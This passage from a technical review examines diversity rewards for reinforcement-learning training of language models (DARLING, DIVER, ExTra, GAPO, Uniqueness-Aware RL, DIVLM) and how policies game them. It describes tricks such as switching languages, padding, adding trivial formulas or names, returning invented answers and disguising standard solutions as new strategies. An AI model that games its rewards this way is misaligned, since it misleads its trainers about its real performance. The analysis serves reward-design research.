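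The word-sequence reward roughly matched DARLING on judged quality, and its lead in creative writing was within the margin of error. Part of its advantage over plain GRPO came from dropping the division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues also dropped the division for the quality-only reward, the length-adjusted win rate for that reward rose to 52.6%.

The difference in variety is much larger, with the word-sequence reward producing 3.59 distinct answers and DARLING 5.49. The word-sequence reward recovered some of the variety that plain GRPO had lost, but the model still gave fewer distinct answers than before training. DARLING also scored slightly higher on varied four-word sequences, 96.0% against 95.6%, although it never rewarded them directly.

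Chat probably had fewer of these problems because of the quality score. In mathematics, the program checks only the final answer, so remarks after it don't lower the score. In chat, a reward model evaluates the whole response and would probably give a lower score to one that changed language or began to discuss its own performance. The chat runs also had a small penalty for drift.

The chat results hint at padding. AlpacaEval's adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers lowered the word-sequence model's win rate by 12.6 points, DARLING's by 10.2 and plain GRPO's by 8.3. Longer answers would explain this pattern, but Li and colleagues don't report the lengths.

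### A trained classifier in place of word counts

DARLING addresses this with the uniqueness score from the earlier group of four, using a classifier to decide which responses differ. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which uses DARLING as a baseline, describes the score in terms of clusters of equivalent responses, with the rarest clusters scoring highest. If five of eight responses solve a problem one way, two another way and one a third way, their scores are 3/7, 6/7 and 1. A copy that is translated or has remarks added after the answer should stay in the original's cluster and gain nothing from the change, provided the classifier recognizes it as a copy.

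The chat classifier learned from human judgments in *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025). They labeled 1,100 pairs of responses, counting two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

Li and colleagues trained their classifier, which could process 8,192 tokens at a time, on 1,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the human labels on 78% of the other 100. Zhang and colleagues report 79% for their classifier, which could process only 512 tokens at a time. With 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the one-point difference doesn't show that either classifier is more accurate. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, agreed with the human labels less often.

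For mathematics, Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label whether pairs of them used different strategies. A smaller model trained on these labels matched them on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. That is higher than the 78% for chat, but the labels came from a language model and people didn't check them. The labeling instructions also allowed two solutions with the same general approach to count as different if they differed meaningfully in important intermediate steps, so a policy might earn some credit by rearranging the algebra.

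Random mistakes by a classifier mostly add noise that averages out over many prompts, but consistent mistakes are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them. As with OP-GRPO's similarity model, the accuracy tests didn't cover text that training had shaped to earn a high score. Zhang and colleagues also chose real-user prompts with English questions and answers, so the chat classifier was probably trained on few translations. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which uses a language model judge to group solutions by strategy, acknowledges that such a judge may be open to reward hacking.

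The mathematics results are good evidence that the classifier improved training. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DARLING's average pass@128 was 10.16 points higher than plain GRPO's. The results are less direct evidence that the classifier stopped the gaming, because Li and colleagues don't report how often DARLING's models switched language or wrote remarks after the answer.

Another approach is to penalize the known exploits. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) identifies language switching and verbosity as ways to hack a diversity reward. Its method, MoDA, measures each response's embedding distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. It rewards that distance only if the response passes a quality gate, whose threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. MoDA also subtracts separate penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

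Such penalties are easy to understand, but each one covers only the exploit it was written for and can have its own loopholes. At least one rule limiting text after the answer has failed in training. A classifier could in principle catch exploits that nobody had listed.

### Repeated answers with new reasons

What should count as different is harder to decide in the sample answers Li and colleagues publish from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The untrained model always answered Amazon to the leather wallet question, while the model trained with DARLING recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The first Bellroy answer mentions slim designs and card slots that don't stretch, and the second mentions the range of styles and the information about materials. Li and colleagues consider the two meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons.

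The user had asked for one suggestion and said they didn't need the thought process. Someone who had seen the first Bellroy answer would learn a little more about Bellroy from the second, but would still have the same store to visit. By NoveltyBench's standard, the difference between the two answers looks superficial. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a failure of diversity with five answers from GPT-4o that all recommend the same Toyota in different sentences.

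Two other samples support this reading. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the trained model answered 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the four responses, including both that chose 53, attribute the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator. A language model answering in plain text has no such generator to run, so this repeated explanation is false. When asked for a random animal, the model chose the quokka twice. One of those answers adds several new facts about where quokkas live, but the choice of animal is the same.

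These samples still show an improvement, because in each case the untrained model gave the same answer four times and the trained model gave three different answers. The paper doesn't report how the classifier judged these pairs, so it is unclear whether the repeated answers earned extra credit for their new rationales. The reward model might also have given longer explanations higher scores, whether or not they made the answers more distinct.

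This uncertainty also affects the main result. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with its own classifier, trained on the same human annotations as the classifier that supplied DARLING's reward. The two classifiers have different architectures, but they could easily share a tendency to treat a new rationale as a new answer. A policy that exploited this tendency would raise both its training reward and its test score. A count by people who hadn't contributed to the training labels would therefore be stronger evidence than the 5.49 distinct answers.

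The pass@128 results in mathematics avoid this problem because a program checks whether any of the 128 answers is correct, so rewording a failed solution doesn't raise the score. DARLING's gain on pass@128 is the best evidence that it produced useful variety, at least in mathematics.

### Other causes of foreign text

Rewards other than uniqueness rewards can also lead a model to mix languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a model trained to reason in the user's language. One of its rewards requires the response to be in that language, and another uses a stronger model to judge the reasoning. M-Thinker often wrote low-quality reasoning that mixed Chinese and English words into the target language. The paper attributes this to the model using its stronger Chinese and English reasoning to score well with the judge, while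 including enough of the target language to pass a crude language detector. MoDA's language penalty could have a similar weakness if its detector were equally crude.

Foreign text can also appear when no reward concerns language or difference from the group. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. Their baseline reward scored each story against a fixed rubric, based on the model's own ability to judge writing. Originality was one of the 13 criteria, but the score didn't depend on how a story compared with others in its group.

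Some stories from this baseline contained non-English tokens. In the published example, a stray token appears in place of the name of a journalist's employer. Motwani and colleagues call this reward hacking, although they don't show that the tokens raised the score. They also link the problem to a steady fall in the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

The baseline's stories also repeated word sequences more than the original model's did, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51. A reward for new word sequences should reduce repetition, so the foreign tokens in these stories probably had a different cause from the language switching in mathematics.

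## Rewarding difference in wrong answers, and the growth in length that followed

Li and colleagues multiplied uniqueness by correctness, so a wrong answer got no reward for being unusual. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a small bonus for difference to the correctness reward. Their method, DIVER, normally gives this bonus only to correct answers. When they also gave it to wrong answers, responses grew far longer and test scores fell sharply.

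The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. The model generated a group of eight responses to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and the training had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Two measures of difference

DIVER's first measure compares wording. It uses BLEU, a similarity score best known from machine translation, which finds the share of a response's word sequences that also occur in another response. BLEU does this separately for each sequence length, usually one to four words, and takes the geometric mean. It also lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the one it is compared with. DIVER subtracts BLEU from 1 and averages the result over the rest of the group:

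$$\mathrm{TD}_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(o_i, o_j)\bigr)$$

The sentences "Add the two numbers and state the sum" and "Add the two numbers and write the sum" share 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 2 of 5 four-word sequences. Their BLEU score is therefore 0.59 and their difference (1 − BLEU) is 0.41, although only a synonym has changed. If the two verbs were "halve" and "double", the mathematics would change but the difference would still be 0.41.

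The second measure compares formulas:

$$\mathrm{ED}_i = \frac{\text{formulas in response } i \text{ that no other response contains}}{\text{all distinct formulas in response } i}$$

If a response contains $x+2=5$, $x=5-2$ and $x=3$, and the other responses contain only the first and last of these, its score is 1/3. A response without formulas scores 0. A program finds the formulas by their typesetting marks. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of the 95 formulas.

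A model can raise either score without finding a new method. If a response copies another one and then adds an equal amount of new text, about half of its word sequences match, so its difference from the original rises from 0 to about 0.5. Writing the same solution twice has the same effect, because BLEU counts a sequence as matching only as many times as it occurs in the other response. This kind of repetition earned no extra reward under Li and colleagues' word-sequence reward.

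Superfluous formulas can raise the score in a similar way. If 4 of a response's 10 formulas are new, adding 5 trivial new ones, such as $7+0=7$, raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60. Renaming $x$ as $t$ could make nearly every formula new without adding any length.

Short responses can score well too. A copy cut off halfway has a BLEU of 0.37 because of the brevity penalty, so its difference is 0.63. A response whose only formula is strange gets full formula credit. The two measures can therefore reward both padding and fragments, and only a training run could show which one a policy would learn.

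### Four ways to pay the bonus

DIVER's normal reward is

$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda \, c_i \min(d_i, 0.65)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $d_i$ is the response's difference from the rest of the group, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The quality gate $c_i$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Hu and colleagues compared this version with three others. The numbers for the gated version come from their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference. They show the other versions' results as curves and describe them in words.

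| Who receives the bonus | Response length | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | About 1,500 tokens | 0.43 |
| All answers | Grew sharply | Fell severely |
| Wrong answers only | Grew sharply | Fell severely |
| All answers, with a length penalty | Growth contained | Still poor |

Hu and colleagues describe the growth in length as reward hacking, in which the model wrote long responses to collect a larger diversity bonus. The curves don't show what the extra text contained. It could have been repetition, new formulas or longer attempts at a solution.

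The damage is surprisingly large for such a small bonus. With a weight of 0.1 and the cap in place, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.065, while a correct one earns at least 1. Correct answers therefore always score higher than wrong ones, so the failure from the earlier group of four can't occur.

Groups with no correct answer probably caused the growth in length. They have no effect under plain GRPO, but if wrong answers can earn the bonus, their rewards vary with difference alone. DIVER then divides by the standard deviation, which can turn small gaps in reward into large advantages. Suppose seven of eight wrong answers have a difference of 0.4 and the eighth has 0.6. Their bonuses are 0.04 and 0.06, but their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would also get +2.65 under plain GRPO.

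A smaller weight would not help, because $\lambda$ scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally and cancels out. Such groups are also common. In a separate experiment in the first version of Hu and colleagues' paper, 17% to 20% of training problems had no correct response. Hu and colleagues don't break down the updates by type of group, so this explanation is an inference from the formula, but it fits their observation that the reward for diversity is much easier to earn than the reward for correctness on hard problems.

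The length penalty reduced the reward for padding, but a wrong answer could still earn the bonus by changing its wording or notation, which helps explain why the penalty didn't restore accuracy. Very long responses may have hurt accuracy by running out of tokens before the final answer, but that can't be the whole explanation if accuracy stayed poor after the penalty had limited their length.

Longer responses are not always a sign of gaming. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately reward length because a longer response has room to try and check more ideas. They also penalize redundancy, which discourages the model from earning the length reward in the easiest way, by repeating itself.

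### The cap and the declining weight

DIVER has two further safeguards. Its cap means a response gains nothing by raising its difference above 0.65. Hu and colleagues gradually lower $\lambda$, so that the policy explores early in training and concentrates on correctness later.

The cap could remove much of the incentive for varied wording. In a later comparison, the trained model's responses had an average text difference of 0.70, above the cap. If training groups were similar, many correct responses would have received the same maximum bonus for text difference. The average formula score was 0.48, so the cap would have mattered less for that measure.

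The declining weight matters only in groups with both correct and wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct, $\lambda$ cancels out just as it does when all are wrong, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of any small constant the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. This may be one reason Hu and colleagues found similar test scores across a range of weights.

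### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that adding a diversity reward directly can change which policy is best. They try to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*, a technique from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns a number, called the potential $\Phi$, to every state and rewards each step by the change in potential:

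$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is a step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for each. If the final potential is zero, every response receives the same total bonus, which therefore can't change which response is best.

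DIVER uses diversity as the potential. The prompt alone has a diversity of zero, so the total shaping reward is $\gamma^T$ times the diversity of the finished response. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the direct bonus that the technique was meant to replace. A lower discount factor would not solve the problem, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a response of 1,500 tokens would keep less than a millionth of its bonus.

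According to the paper's theorem, for any constant weight, the best policies under the new reward are the same as under correctness alone. The earlier group of four is a counterexample, because with a weight of 2, endless new nonsense earned a higher reward than repeating the correct answer. The equivalence also fails at smaller weights, because two policies that are always correct get the same reward for correctness but different new rewards if one is more varied.

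The proof fails at the last step of the response, because it relates the value of each state to that of the next, and a finished response has no next state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Hu and colleagues cite for their method, warns that the best policy could change unless the potential is zero in all final states. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the potential of the final state is also left over in tasks of limited length. Because the final state depends on the policy, it concludes that maximizing the shaped reward is not the same as maximizing the original one.

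Setting the final potential to zero would make the theorem hold, but it would also make the bonus useless. Potential-based shaping normally helps by giving an agent feedback before the end of a task. DIVER gives GRPO only one total bonus per response, and that total would always be zero if the potential were zero at the start and end.

The reward used in training departs even further from the theorem's assumptions, which are a constant weight and a potential that depends only on the state. DIVER's weight declines, and its diversity score depends on the other responses in the group. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes lowering the weight to zero as another way to preserve the best policy. Hu and colleagues say they reduce the weight gradually, but not whether it reaches zero.

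The theorem covers a bonus given to every response, and the ablation showed that giving the bonus to every response damaged training. This result alone wouldn't refute a claim about the best policy, since training can fail to find that policy. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that a model may neglect correctness despite the theorem. But the algebra shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, and the ablation suggests that the correctness gate protected training.

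### Adding the bonus after normalization

A different team, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, also pays for novelty only among correct answers, but adds the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} + w\,b_i$$

For a correct response, $b_i$ is 1 minus the response's highest embedding similarity to any other correct response in the group or to any of the six most recent stored correct responses to that prompt. For a wrong response, $b_i$ is zero. The first term is zero when all rewards in the group are equal.

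ExTra's use of the highest similarity makes it harder to gain reward by repeating an unusual answer. Under DIVER's text measure, two identical responses can both score well if they differ from the other six. In ExTra, each would have a near-perfect match and receive almost no reward. The stored responses also reduce the reward for repeating a trick that the policy used on the same prompt earlier in training.

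The following table uses the earlier group of eight responses, in which seven have a difference score of 0.4 and one has 0.6. DIVER's weight is 0.1, and ExTra's is its default of 1. For simplicity, both methods use the same difference scores.

| Advantage of the unusual response / each other response | All eight wrong | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| DIVER's bonus paid to all answers | +2.65 / −0.38 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
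| DIVER with the correctness gate | 0 / 0 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| ExTra | 0 / 0 | +0.60 / +0.40 |

The gate removes the incentive to produce varied wrong answers. But when all eight answers are correct, DIVER still makes seven of them less likely because they are slightly less unusual than the eighth. ExTra makes all eight more likely and modestly favors the unusual one.

Hu, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Adding only the novelty bonus to plain GRPO raised average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method also has a component for problems where the model produces no correct answers, which selects a promising partial solution and has the model continue from there. It reached 52.0% pass@1 and 73.2% pass@16.

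Large novelty bonuses still hurt accuracy despite the gate. With the second component in place, raising the novelty weight from 1 to 5 lowered pass@1 to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, compared with 48.0% and 65.2% with no novelty bonus. A wrong answer still can't outrank a correct one at this weight, but the bonus can affect the update more than correctness does. If half the group is correct, correctness adds 1 to each correct answer's advantage, while a novelty score of 0.4 adds 2.

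### What a correctness gate leaves open

A correct response passes a correctness gate even if it only repeats an old method with renamed variables, extra formulas or irrelevant text after the answer. Hu, Jia and colleagues compared a bonus for embedding novelty with a bonus for new four-word sequences, using the same gate for both. Pass@1 was similar (52.0% and 51.0%), but pass@16 was 73.2% with embeddings and 68.2% with word sequences. They suggest that the word-based bonus rewarded paraphrases. The scores are consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not count paraphrases.

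One of DIVER's published examples shows how small the difference between two correct responses can be. The problem asks for the smallest $k$ that allows at least 2,009 lists of $k$ real numbers in which the product of the whole list equals the square of each number. Hu and colleagues present two responses as diverse and coherent. Both reach the correct answer, 12, by counting lists of 1s and −1s with an even number of −1s. One finds the count by a symmetry argument and the other by adding binomial coefficients.

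Both responses also wrongly omit the list of all zeros, which satisfies the condition, from their count of $2^{k-1}$ lists. The omission doesn't affect the final answer, so a gate that checks only that answer would pass both.

DIVER improved accuracy. With both measures combined, its average score on six sets of mathematics problems was 43.1, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO baseline with a looser limit on updates. Its pass@32 was 70.5, compared with 67.6. But the model trained with DIVER gave less varied responses than the baseline, according to both of DIVER's measures and two measures of semantic similarity.

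| | DIVER | GRPO baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Text difference | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| Formula difference | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| Embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Pass@8 | 60.8 | 57.4 |

Hu and colleagues cite the agreement between these measures as evidence that their own capture meaningful diversity. The comparison covers only four trained models and includes wrong answers, which can differ from one another in many ways. Counting distinct methods among correct answers would better test whether the gated bonus encouraged useful variety.

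The gate also works only when answers can be checked. For an essay or a story, a designer has to use a quality threshold instead.

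## Rewarding rare answers, and the invalid or off-topic outliers it can favor

The bonuses in DIVER and ExTra depend on how far a response lies from the rest of its group. Another approach counts how many responses give the same answer and gives rare answers a larger reward. But a mistake is often the rarest answer in a group, so the trainer needs a reliable way to recognize valid answers.

Validity is easiest to check when the prompt lists every option. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models 100 times each to pick one country from a list of eight. ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose Japan 87%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Germany 82%. When the researchers shuffled the list before every request, ChatGPT-4o still chose Japan 73% of the time, but Gemini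 chose Germany only 48% of the time.

### GAPO's reward for infrequent answers

Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), keeps GRPO's update and changes only the reward:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(f_i - \dfrac{1}{L}\right) & \text{if answer } i \text{ is on the list} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the number of items on the list, and $f_i$ is the share of the group's valid answers that match answer $i$. An answer earns 1 if its share is $1/L$, which is what it would be if the valid answers were spread evenly over the list. Rarer answers earn more, and more common ones earn less. Even if every valid answer is the same, each earns $1/L$, so an invalid answer can never outrank a valid one.

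Suppose a policy answers the country question eight times. It gives Japan six times, Kenya once and Atlantis once.

| | Each Japan | Kenya | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the validity check | 0.27 | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Advantage (group average 0.20) | +0.07 | +0.78 | −1.20 |
| Reward without the check | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advantage (group average 0.53) | −0.16 | +0.47 | +0.47 |

The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Without the check, Atlantis counts as another rare answer, and the update raises its probability exactly as much as Kenya's.

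Further training would make this worse. A policy that chose evenly among the eight countries would sometimes repeat itself and would average a reward of 0.89 in groups of eight. A policy that chose evenly among a thousand invented names would almost never repeat itself and would average 1.00. With the check, the invented names would average −1.

The invalid answer also changes the advantages of the valid ones. Japan's advantage is slightly positive in the checked version because Atlantis lowers the group average. Without Atlantis, the same seven valid answers would give Japan an advantage of −0.10. A policy that makes many mistakes therefore gets less pressure to vary its valid answers. If every response in a group is Japan, there is no pressure, because all the rewards are equal.

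Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items and tested them on lists from new categories. They measured how far each model's choices were from an even distribution, counting invalid answers against the model. This distance fell from 0.43 to 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 0.31 to 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They claim that GAPO's update is unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' proof about group-dependent rewards.

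The training carried over to questions without a list. When the researchers asked 500 times for a city, a celebrity or another kind of item, the larger model's average number of unique answers rose from 24 to 147. This result is harder to interpret than the list test because an invented city raises the count just as a real one does.

The model's creative writing also became more varied, although GAPO never trained it on writing. Average embedding distance across eight tasks rose from 0.20 to 0.41. For short poems, the distance rose only from 0.17 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.73 to 0.93, so much of the new variety in the poems may have been in wording rather than meaning.

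### Counting strategies in mathematics

Matching answers to a list doesn't work for mathematical solutions, which can use different words for the same method. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count strategies instead. In one of their examples, two solutions to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ that use the quadratic formula share a strategy, even if one shows more steps. Factoring the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ is a different strategy.

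Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, has three steps:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer.
2. A larger model from the same family reads all eight solutions together and sorts them into clusters by overall strategy. Its instructions are to ignore differences in details such as variable names, algebraic rearrangement and length.
3. The trainer calculates the usual GRPO advantages from correctness, then reduces them for solutions in large clusters.

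The resulting advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{n_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the solution's cluster, $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is plain GRPO.

The weight is positive, so it can't change the sign of an advantage. A wrong answer in a group with some correct ones always becomes less likely, however unusual its strategy. In an invented group of eight solutions with $\alpha = 1$, five reach the correct answer by the standard method, and a sixth uses the standard method but makes an error. The other two each use a method that no other solution uses, and only one of them is correct.

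| | Correct, standard method (five) | Correct, rare method | Wrong, standard method | Wrong, rare method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Advantage under GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage under Uniqueness-Aware RL | +0.10 | +0.58 | −0.29 | −1.73 |

The bad outlier gets the largest penalty in the group. A diagram in the paper shows wrong, common solutions with the lowest advantage, but the formula reduces their penalty. An error made with the standard method receives only a sixth of the penalty it would under plain GRPO.

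The weight also has no effect when all eight solutions are correct, because their advantages are zero before the weighting. DIVER and ExTra still favor unusual answers in such groups. Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore avoids penalizing correct answers for being ordinary, but it does not encourage new strategies on problems the policy always solves.

### Results on pass@k

Hu, Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or exceeded both plain GRPO and the untrained model on pass@k at most values of $k$, with the clearest gains when $k$ was above about 32. The table shows the average height of each pass@k curve for $k$ up to 256, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is how they summarize the curves.

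| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | Olympiad physics | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

On the three mathematics and physics tests, plain GRPO made the model perform worse than it did before training. Uniqueness-Aware RL avoided that loss and improved on the original model in two of the three. The difference in medicine was very small.

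Pass@k doesn't show which strategies a model used, so Hu, Wang and colleagues examined solutions to 20 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They collected human solutions to each problem, merged those that shared a core idea, and checked which ideas appeared among the correct answers in 32 samples. The trained model covered more ideas than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of the five ideas to all five.

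This is better evidence of real variety than a count of clusters, because a reworded solution maps to an idea the model has already covered. But the comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the uniqueness weight from that of reinforcement learning in general.

The researchers also cite the policy's entropy, which fell under plain GRPO and stayed higher and more stable under their method. This is weaker evidence because, as they argue themselves, word choice can become more random without any new strategy.

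### A familiar solution that looks new

The judge reads a solution's text, which can be misleading. A solution might be labeled a symmetry argument and mention symmetry in a few places, but then use the standard calculation. If the judge put one of the five standard correct solutions above in a cluster of its own, that solution's advantage would rise from +0.10 to +0.58.

Disguising a standard solution as a new one can also increase its penalty. If the judge put the incorrect standard solution in its own cluster, the penalty would grow from −0.29 to −1.73. The weight magnifies both gains and losses, so disguise helps only solutions that are correct more often than the group's average. A policy could still learn to disguise its standard method on problems where that method is reliable. This follows from the formula, but Hu, Wang and colleagues don't describe it happening in training.

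How easily a policy could do this depends on the judge. Its instructions require "completely distinct" overall strategies before it separates two solutions. But it also has to state its own criteria for each group, so it might separate solutions differently from one group to the next. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clustering mistakes may make the uniqueness signal less accurate. The main text of the January 2026 paper gives no rate of agreement between the judge and people, or between repeated judgments of the same solutions. Li and colleagues did check their equivalence classifier for mathematics against held-out labels.

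A weak correctness check gives the model another way to game the reward. One of the published physics training problems asks for a proof that a product of vectors equals 0, and the reference answer is 0. Because the question already contains the answer, a response could pass with an invalid proof. That proof might also differ from every other solution in the group, and it would then receive the full advantage of a rare strategy.

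### Quality thresholds for open-ended writing

For open-ended writing, a trainer can set a threshold on a reward model's score, but has to decide how good is good enough. Albalak and colleagues tested one answer to this in a baseline called Diversified GRPO. Its basic reward is

$$r_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - T}{\tau}\right) \times D_i$$

where $s_i$ is the reward model's score, $D_i$ is the response's average embedding distance from the rest of the group, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold $T$ was −5, and $\tau$, which controls how sharply the function rises, was 1. A score of −7 therefore gives a quality factor of 0.12, a score of −5 gives 0.50, a score of −3 gives 0.88 and a score of 0 gives 0.99.

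This is a soft version of a quality gate. It removes most of the reward for very bad responses, but above a score of about 0, a higher score adds almost nothing to the reward, while a greater distance still increases it. Suppose a full answer has a score of 5 and a distance of 0.20, and an odd fragment has a score of −3 and a distance of 0.35. The full answer receives a reward of 0.20 and the fragment receives 0.31.

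Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on NoveltyBench, taking 64 responses to each prompt. The number of distinct answers rose from 18.1 to 37.1, while quality, as scored by a different model, fell from 90.5 to 87.5 out of 100. When they also multiplied the reward by each response's distance from the original model's answers, quality fell further, to 77.3, and the number of distinct answers dropped to 33.4.

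The table compares the methods trained with that extra factor. The filtered count includes only responses that were at least as good as the original model's average for the prompt and clearly different from that model's answers.

| | Quality | Distinct answers | Distinct answers after filtering | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | – | 261 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 23 |
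| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 410 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 141 |

Diversified GRPO had fewer than a quarter as many distinct answers left after filtering, and its responses had shrunk to less than a tenth of their original length. Asked for the coolest unsolved problem, the model once answered "primes + even numbers = infinity", which the judge gave a quality score of 11. Asked for a respected job, it once answered "leadership, vision, execution", which isn't a job. These are among its worst responses. Some of its other short answers scored above 90, so brevity alone doesn't make an answer bad.

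Albalak and colleagues tried giving quality more weight by raising the quality factor to powers of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, but the quality score stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. The shape of the threshold probably explains this. Squaring a number close to 1 leaves it close to 1, so the fragment in the example would still earn 0.27, against 0.20 for the full answer. Raising $T$ to 0 would be more effective, because the fragment's reward would fall to 0.02 while the full answer's would hardly change.

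Using a larger group didn't reliably help either. Quality rose to 81.5 with 32 responses per group but fell to 69.1 with 64, which also produced the fewest distinct answers.

DARLING uses the raw reward-model score, so better writing always earns more. This preserved more quality, but responses became longer and 86% of them used lists, up from 43% for the original model. DARLING also changed the use of common function words such as "the" and "of" more than the other methods did. Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of its distance from the original model was a change of style.

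Their own method, creative priming, trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, such as an unusual angle to consider, and rewards the hint based on the responses it leads to. The model that writes the answers can't learn to produce fragments because its weights never change. It can still fail on a particular hint, and in one case it repeated the user's question and received a quality score of 0.

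### Comparing stories by genre, style, tone and names

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) introduce DIVLM, a method that compares stories by their labels. They don't use word overlap or embedding distance as rewards because they consider such measures vulnerable to reward hacking. For each group of ten stories, a judge model assigns every story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral). It also lists the named entities, including the main characters.

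The rewards for genre, style and tone favor an even spread. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is 3, 3 and 4. A story whose tone occurs three or four times earns 1, minus a deduction if too many tones have the same count. A story whose tone occurs only once earns 0.67, so the only humorous story earns less than it would as one of three. If all ten stories share a tone, the reward falls to 0. There are nine genres, though, so an even split puts only about one story in each, and a story alone in its genre can earn full credit.

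Names need another formula, since there is no fixed list to spread them over:

$$R_{\text{names}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v \in Q}\frac{g(v) - 1}{G - 1}\right)^{h}$$

$Q$ is the set of names in the story, $g(v)$ is the number of stories in the group that contain the name $v$, and $h$ was 5 in the final experiments. A story with three names, one of which appears in five of the ten stories, earns 0.45. Adding seven new names raises the reward to 0.80 because the repeated name then makes up a smaller share of the names.

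The policy learned to do this, and with the formula above, the average number of unique names per group rose from 28 before training to 62 afterwards. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then capped the denominator at the number of names the original model typically used. If the cap were three in the example, the seven extra names would leave the reward at 0.45. In training, the capped version produced 26 unique names per group and reduced repeated names from 4.7 to 1.5. A softer penalty for unusual numbers of names was less effective, leaving 49 unique names per group.

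Like OP-GRPO's coverage rate, the capped reward has a denominator that extra items can't enlarge.

### A quality threshold with one failure allowed

The average of the four diversity scores, $R_{\text{div}}$, counts only if a story passes a quality threshold:

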